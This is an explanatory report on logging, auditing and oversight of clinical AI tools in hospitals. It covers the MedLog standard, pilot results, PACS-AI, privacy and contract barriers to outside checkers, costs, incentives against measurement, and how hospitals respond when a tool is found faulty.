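If the FDA has independent clinicians review a sample of a tool's real answers, the reviewers will need those answers and each patient's chart as it stood at the time. Hospitals have no standard way of storing the answers and charts together. They also have limited money for such reviews and some reasons not to want them.

### What to record

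For each recommendation, a checker needs the version of the tool and its underlying model, the input, the output, what the clinician did, and what happened to the patient. Without the input, the checker can't tell whether a 132 mg dose came from a wrong weight in the chart or from the assistant's own mistake. The checker also needs the version to tell whether the rate of unsafe recommendations doubled because the vendor replaced the language model.

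Health record systems keep audit logs of who did what in a chart and when, but Noori and colleagues report that these logs don't capture the use of AI models. Many hospitals also lack a current list of their models. Black Book Research surveyed 230 senior leaders in the US and the EU for *Healthcare Machine Learning Hits Production Scale as Governance Falls Behind* (2026), and reported that only 29% of their organisations could produce a complete list within 48 hours. The figure is a rough guide because it comes from a market research firm's press release.

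MedLog, the logging standard behind the Bern study, is designed to fill this gap. It creates one record with nine fields each time software calls a model.

| Field | Example for the dosing assistant |
|---|---|
| Header | Time, server, record number and version of the MedLog format |
| Model instance | Version of the assistant and of the language model underneath |
| User | The ordering screen that called the model, and the doctor who was using it |
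| Target | The patient's record number |
| Inputs | Weight 80 kg, creatinine clearance 25 mL/min, the doctor's question and the developer's instructions to the model |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | The parts of the drug label that the assistant looked up |
| Outputs | "80 mg every 12 hours", with the reasons the doctor saw |
| Outcomes | The doctor ordered 80 mg once a day; the patient had no bleed within 30 days |
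| Feedback | "Wrong interval for this kidney function" |

The software sends the first five fields when the call starts, so a call that crashes still leaves a record. It adds the other fields as they become available, even months later.

A hospital must also log the times a tool did not raise an alert. In Bern, the software stored every prediction, one for each patient every five minutes. The researchers used these records to find that BEACON underestimated risk when laboratory results were old. In a Vietnamese pilot, the software created a record only when the predicted risk crossed 50%. Such a log can show how many alerts were false, but it does not record the patients the tool missed.

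### Four pilots

| Place | What the tool does | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warns of circulatory and respiratory failure | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicts severe tetanus from a pulse sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Reads charts to complete a sepsis quality report | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

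The New York pilot shows why a complete log is worth having as well as a weekly sample. Epic's appointment model predicted that patients would miss 32% of evening appointments, but they missed 59%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, so a reviewer who read 20 random records a week throughout the pilot would probably not have seen one.

In San Diego, the software repeatedly sent a language model the same questions about each patient. The model's answers agreed 95% of the time on average, but for 37% of patients it gave conflicting answers at least once about whether a note showed that the patient had already left the hospital. A checker couldn't have found these conflicts in a log with only one answer per patient.

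The four pilots, three of them small, show that logging is feasible and finds faults, but not that it makes patients safer. Noori's co-authors include employees of Epic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which makes adoption more likely but also gives influence over the format to companies whose products would be logged.

### Storage and privacy

Noori and colleagues estimate that a hospital would produce gigabytes to terabytes of MedLog data a day. Text takes up little of this. If each of the dosing assistant's records takes 100 kilobytes, 2,000 recommendations a week fill about 10 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Scans take far more space, as do records of agents that make dozens of model calls for one task.

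To save space, a hospital can log everything during a pilot and just after each update, and log only a sample the rest of the time. It can also keep summaries for years and delete the details sooner. If the sample includes only high-risk cases, the hospital will miss a slow decline in the tool's performance on ordinary ones.

A record can also hold a pointer to a chart entry or scan instead of a copy, which protects privacy too because the log then contains less about the patient. But the pointer has to lead to the value as it was when the assistant used it, so the record system must keep old values. Suppose the assistant uses the wrong weight of 132 kg for the 60 kg patient, and a nurse later corrects it. If the pointer leads to the corrected weight, the assistant will appear to have miscalculated.

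Because the logs identify patients and clinicians, MedLog calls for encryption and the same access controls as the health record. Only de-identified records or totals leave the hospital.

Any log of this kind will miss some use. If a doctor asks a public chatbot about enoxaparin on her own phone, the hospital has no record of the answer.

### PACS-AI

Hospitals can already run something similar for medical images. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that runs imaging models on a hospital's own computers. Six Canadian institutions have installed it, though four use it mainly on old scans. Most of the usage data come from the Montreal Heart Institute.

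PACS-AI logs each model's inputs, outputs, version and running time, and what the clinician did with the result. It also records why a model did not run. Over about six weeks in 2026, heart imaging models in Montreal completed 515 of 607 jobs. The other 92 failed because the imaging study contained no images of the right type. With many other tools, a clinician would see only that no result had appeared.

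Clinicians can rate each result, and a negative rating opens a short list of reasons. Over 13 weeks they rated 638 results, 78% of them positively. The most common complaint, in 41 cases, was a missed finding that mattered clinically. But these ratings cover only 15% of the reports, and clinicians look more often at flagged or disputed cases, so 78% isn't an estimate of accuracy.

Kadoury and colleagues also found that the same model could give different results with different versions of PyTorch, a common software library. A log that records only the model's version would not show this change. The group now ships each model with ten test scans, so that every hospital can confirm it gets the expected results before using the model.

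### Four barriers to access

A good log is useless to an outside checker who can't see it.

| Barrier | Workable arrangement | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The checker gets inputs and outputs but not the model's code, and agrees not to copy the model | The checker can show that a tool fails, but often not why |
| Contract terms | Hospitals buy only if they may test the tool, share logs with a checker and publish results | A small hospital has little bargaining power |
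| Privacy law | The checker's program runs inside the hospital, and only counts leave | Nobody outside can reread a disputed case |
| Incompatible systems | A gateway between the record system and the tools writes every model call in one format | The gateway doesn't see tools that clinicians use elsewhere |

Developers have a legitimate worry about secrecy. Noori and colleagues warn that someone with many of a model's inputs and outputs could train an imitation of the model, or work out which patients' data the developer trained it on. The risk grows with the amount of data, and a checker needs little. A sample of 20 recommendations a week is about 1,000 a year, compared with more than 100,000 in the assistant's full log.

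A supplier's wish to keep its code secret doesn't justify hiding the results of checks on the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 limits how far suppliers of certified health record software can restrict what customers say about it, including users' experiences. A startup that sells a separate dosing assistant may not be certified, so the hospital's contract has to protect the right to publish. An opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review recommends that contracts also require notice of changes, audit logs, incident reports and performance figures for patient subgroups.

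US privacy law lets a hospital share identifiable records with a contractor that reviews quality on its behalf. This is the easiest legal route, but the contractor works for the hospital. A more independent checker could receive only counts instead of identifiable records. Each month, the checker's program could draw a random sample of cases inside the hospital, and clinicians could grade them there. The program would then send out the tool's version, the number of cases reviewed and the number graded unsafe.

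Even counts can identify people. If a small hospital reports one unsafe recommendation for a patient over 90, local staff may know who the patient was. The usual remedy is to withhold small numbers, but unsafe recommendations are rare, so that would hide the figures that matter most.

Hospitals can compute a shared total without revealing their own counts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C found 1, 0 and 3 unsafe recommendations. A adds its 1 to a secret random number, say 500, and passes 501 to B. B adds 0 and passes on 501, C adds 3 and returns 504, and A subtracts 500 to get the total of 4. Neither B nor C can work out A's count from the number it received. Real systems use stronger versions of this method, because here two hospitals could combine what they know to work out the third's count. The method also can't detect a hospital that enters a false count, so the checker needs the right to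 regrade some cases on site.

PACS-AI is a model for combining privacy with compatibility. The same packaged software can run on several hospitals' archives without patient data leaving them. A legal assessment under Québec's strict health privacy law found no structural barrier to the platform. The platform still needs a separate connection to each hospital's network and a powerful graphics processor at each site.

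### Who can afford to check

The best figures on how many US hospitals check their models come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, meaning models that classify patients or give them a risk score. The percentages below are shares of those hospitals.

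| | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate accuracy | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Evaluate bias | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluate or monitor after installation | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

An earlier analysis of the 2023 answers, led by Paige Nong at the University of Minnesota, found lower rates, with 61% of hospitals that had predictive models evaluating them for accuracy and 44% for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). These figures are close to the middle column, so Nong's team probably counted only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models. Hospitals have made some progress, but comparing the 61% with the newer 82% would exaggerate it.

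Of the 71% of hospitals that use predictive AI, 58% monitor most of their models, which suggests that about 41% of all hospitals do so. Another 30% use predictive AI but monitor few of their models, monitor none, or don't know how many they monitor.

Even the 41% may be too high. Only about half of the hospitals responded, they described their own practice, and the survey didn't measure how good the monitoring was. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports interviews with 27 health care leaders in 2026, some of whom used "validation" to mean checking that a tool fitted the workflow. Digital Health Insights reports that panellists at a July 2026 meeting of hospital technology leaders complained that governance often stops once a tool is live.

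In 2024, 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* finds that, after adjustment for other characteristics, belonging to a system raised the likelihood of adoption by 27 percentage points, and being large rather than small raised it by 15. Among the hospitals in Nong's study, those with high operating margins, their own models or a parent system were more likely to test for accuracy and bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Poorer hospitals may be the least able to test models but have the greatest need to, because they tend to buy models off the shelf that may have been built for quite different patients.

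Published cost estimates are scarce. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says people at large health systems put the cost of properly vetting one complex algorithm at $300,000 to $500,000. This estimate is second-hand and covers how the hospital uses the algorithm as well as a test of its accuracy.

A $300,000 evaluation looks expensive next to what hospitals plan to spend on AI safety. Advisory Board (2025) reports a Black Book survey of 182 hospital leaders in which the median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its IT quality or safety budget on AI governance and safety. The median was 6.8% at large systems and 2.3% at small hospitals. At 2.3%, a small hospital would need an IT quality or safety budget of about $13 million to pay for one such evaluation.

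Much of the vetting work is the same everywhere. If each of the 95 organisations that run Epic's second sepsis model had it vetted separately at Cohen's prices, they would spend $28 million to $48 million in total. If half of the work could be done once and shared, they would save nearly half of that sum.

Reviewing a sample costs much less than the first evaluation. Twenty recommendations a week at five minutes each take 87 hours a year. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is about $13,000 per tool, not counting the software. The problem is the number of tools. Inova has about 70 AI features and adds 12 or more a month, so the total could double in six months. Its chief data and AI officer told TechTarget that adding tools to the monitoring platform took six to eight weeks. If every new feature takes that long, 17 to 22 are waiting at any time. A health system in this position should monitor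 the drug and sepsis tools before those that draft routine letters.

### Why each party may prefer not to measure

A developer that publishes its error rate while its competitors publish nothing looks like the only company with errors. If its product is a regulated device, the developer may also have to report a fault it finds to the FDA within 30 days. Real error cases help the developer improve the product, but it can collect those privately.

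A hospital pays for the checking while other hospitals share the benefit. Checking can also increase the hospital's legal risk. Suppose a review in March shows that the dosing assistant often recommends double doses for patients with weak kidneys. The hospital keeps using it, and in June such a patient bleeds to death. The March review would be strong evidence against the hospital. Without it, the family's lawyer would have to show that a reasonable hospital would have looked for the fault.

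Not monitoring also carries legal risk. The Becker's article describes failure to monitor as a possible ground for corporate negligence. As more hospitals monitor their models, a hospital that doesn't will find it harder to argue that its conduct was reasonable. But a lawyer advising on one tool this year may still consider a written record of a fault riskier than no record.

Health insurers have a reason to demand checks because they pay for the bleeds and strokes, but they usually see bills, not recommendations. If a better apixaban dose prevents a stroke in five years, the patient may also have a different insurer by then. Hospitals' malpractice insurers have a stronger interest and could charge less to hospitals that monitor. To set the discount, they would need data on how often faulty tools lead to claims, and there is little such data without monitoring. They may also share the hospitals'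 fear that monitoring would create written evidence.

Clinicians may worry that a log of the tool also tracks them. MedLog's user field can identify the doctor or nurse by name or number. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* describes a Black Book survey of 202 nurses in August 2026. In the survey, 51% of nurses said that data from AI systems fed into performance reviews or coaching, and only 38% felt safe overriding AI. A third were less willing to report a near miss. The sample is small and the firm sells market research, but the risk is plausible. If nurses stop overriding bad alerts because someone counts their overrides, the log will show high agreement with the tool even if they don't trust it.

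Protecting clinicians is fairly simple. The log can hold a code instead of the clinician's name, and the hospital can promise in writing not to use the log for discipline except in cases of deliberate harm. Noori and colleagues also want clinicians to be strongly represented on the bodies that govern the logs.

Hospitals need legal protection for what they find, and US law already provides some. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send safety analyses in confidence to a recognised patient safety organisation, and courts generally can't demand them. The Act doesn't protect medical records or other original documents, so a court might be able to obtain a MedLog record even when it can't obtain the hospital's analysis of it.

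Keeping a hospital's findings confidential can hide a known fault from the patients it injured. A better rule would protect checking but not a failure to act on the results. For example, a hospital's findings could stay confidential if it paused or corrected the tool within 30 days and told affected patients, and lose that protection if it did neither. Competing developers need a different rule that requires all of them to publish the same measures, so that no company suffers for publishing first.

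### The dispute over assurance laboratories

One way to share the cost is to have a few specialised laboratories test tools for everyone. Cohen describes the Biden administration's plan for "assurance labs", private organisations that would vet algorithms against agreed standards in partnership with the government. CHAI, the coalition that co-wrote the Joint Commission's guidance, set out to build a network of these labs.

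In WBUR's *This doctor says he can make AI in health care safer*, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, argues that hospitals often buy models without any data on how they perform in patients like their own, and that laboratories could test the models for hospitals that can't. Robert Califf, who led the FDA under Biden, said the agency "couldn't possibly hire enough people" to regulate the field alone.

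The main objection to the laboratories is about who would control them. Large CHAI members that build models could write standards that suit their own products and that a startup can't afford to meet. WBUR's presenter asked Anderson how a largely for-profit industry could avoid the pitfalls of regulating itself. According to Cohen, the Trump administration agrees there is a problem and has signalled that it dislikes this solution, but it hasn't fully set out its own.

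Others doubt that a new body is necessary. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* reports that Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, and Kev Coleman, a fellow at the Paragon Health Institute, believe the FDA already has the legal powers it needs. Some of the lawyers who studied the FDA's 2026 discussion paper disagree, at least about continuous monitoring of generative AI.

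CHAI now calls the laboratories "quality assurance resources" and says some could help poorer hospitals monitor tools after installation. In 2025 it announced a national registry where health systems would report how models perform locally, using common measures. Eleven founding systems, including Kaiser Permanente, Mount Sinai and Stanford, were to choose the measures.

For continuous checking, the registry is a better idea than the original laboratories, because a laboratory that tests a tool once can't detect a later decline. But the hospitals would report on themselves, and they could leave out bad months. CHAI's "stamp of approval" is misleadingly named, because a developer earns it by correctly completing a form about its model, not by reaching a level of accuracy.

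The objections are good reasons to change who runs the testing laboratories, but not to make every hospital repeat the same test. The rules for medical laboratories show how to make that change. The government could approve the testing bodies and bar them from selling or developing tools, and they could publish every result.

### After an alarm

A check protects patients only if someone can act on its results. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI made more than one group accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter made four groups accountable. Several groups may catch more faults, but each can also wait for another to act. The health policy institute Duke-Margolis (2026) calls for clear ownership of each tool's risks throughout its life.

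Stopping a tool should be easier than restarting it. The pharmacist on duty should be able to pause the dosing assistant at any hour without permission. The hospital's committee could restart it only after finding the cause of the problem, testing the correction and getting the outside checker's agreement. The outside checker should also be able to order a pause if it finds a serious fault, though its staff may not know what else in the hospital depends on the tool.

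Some alarms don't justify pausing the tool, because they are false or reflect a change that barely matters, like Clalit's new LDH test kit. The hospital should decide beforehand which alarms stop the tool at once and which start an investigation with a deadline. PACS-AI takes a middle course by retesting the model in silent mode when it breaches a fairness limit, and returning to an earlier version if the problem persists.

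In the 2026 Black Book survey, only 22% of organisations could keep a vendor's previous model when an update performed worse. A contract for the dosing assistant should therefore guarantee access to the previous version for some months after each update.

If no earlier version is available, staff and simpler rules have to take over, and the hospital needs to know whether it has enough staff. Pharmacists who spent five minutes on each of the assistant's 2,000 weekly recommendations would need 167 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. If they worked out doses only for the 100 or so patients with weak kidneys, they would need about eight hours, and a fixed rule based on the drug label could cover the simple cases. For a sepsis alert, the fallback is regular checks by nurses, which may have become less frequent since the alert was introduced, so the hospital should practise working without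 it.

The hospital must also find the patients whom the fault may have harmed. If the unsafe rate doubles and the chart takes 20 weeks to raise an alarm, the assistant will have made 40,000 recommendations by then. If the log records the version and inputs for each one, staff can select those from the faulty version and, if the fault affects only patients with weak kidneys, narrow the search to about 2,000 patient records. Without that information, they would have to search all 40,000 or guess which patients were affected.

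Other hospitals need to hear about the fault quickly. The developer knows which hospitals use its product, but it may want to wait until it is certain. Contracts could require it to warn every customer within, say, three days of a credible report, and the checker should be free to send its own warning. A useful notice identifies the tool and version, the date the problem began and the kind of patient affected, and includes a test case with no real patient's data. For the dosing assistant, the test case could be an invented 80 kg patient with a clot and a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min. Any hospital could enter that patient within minutes and see whether its own copy recommends one or two injections a day.
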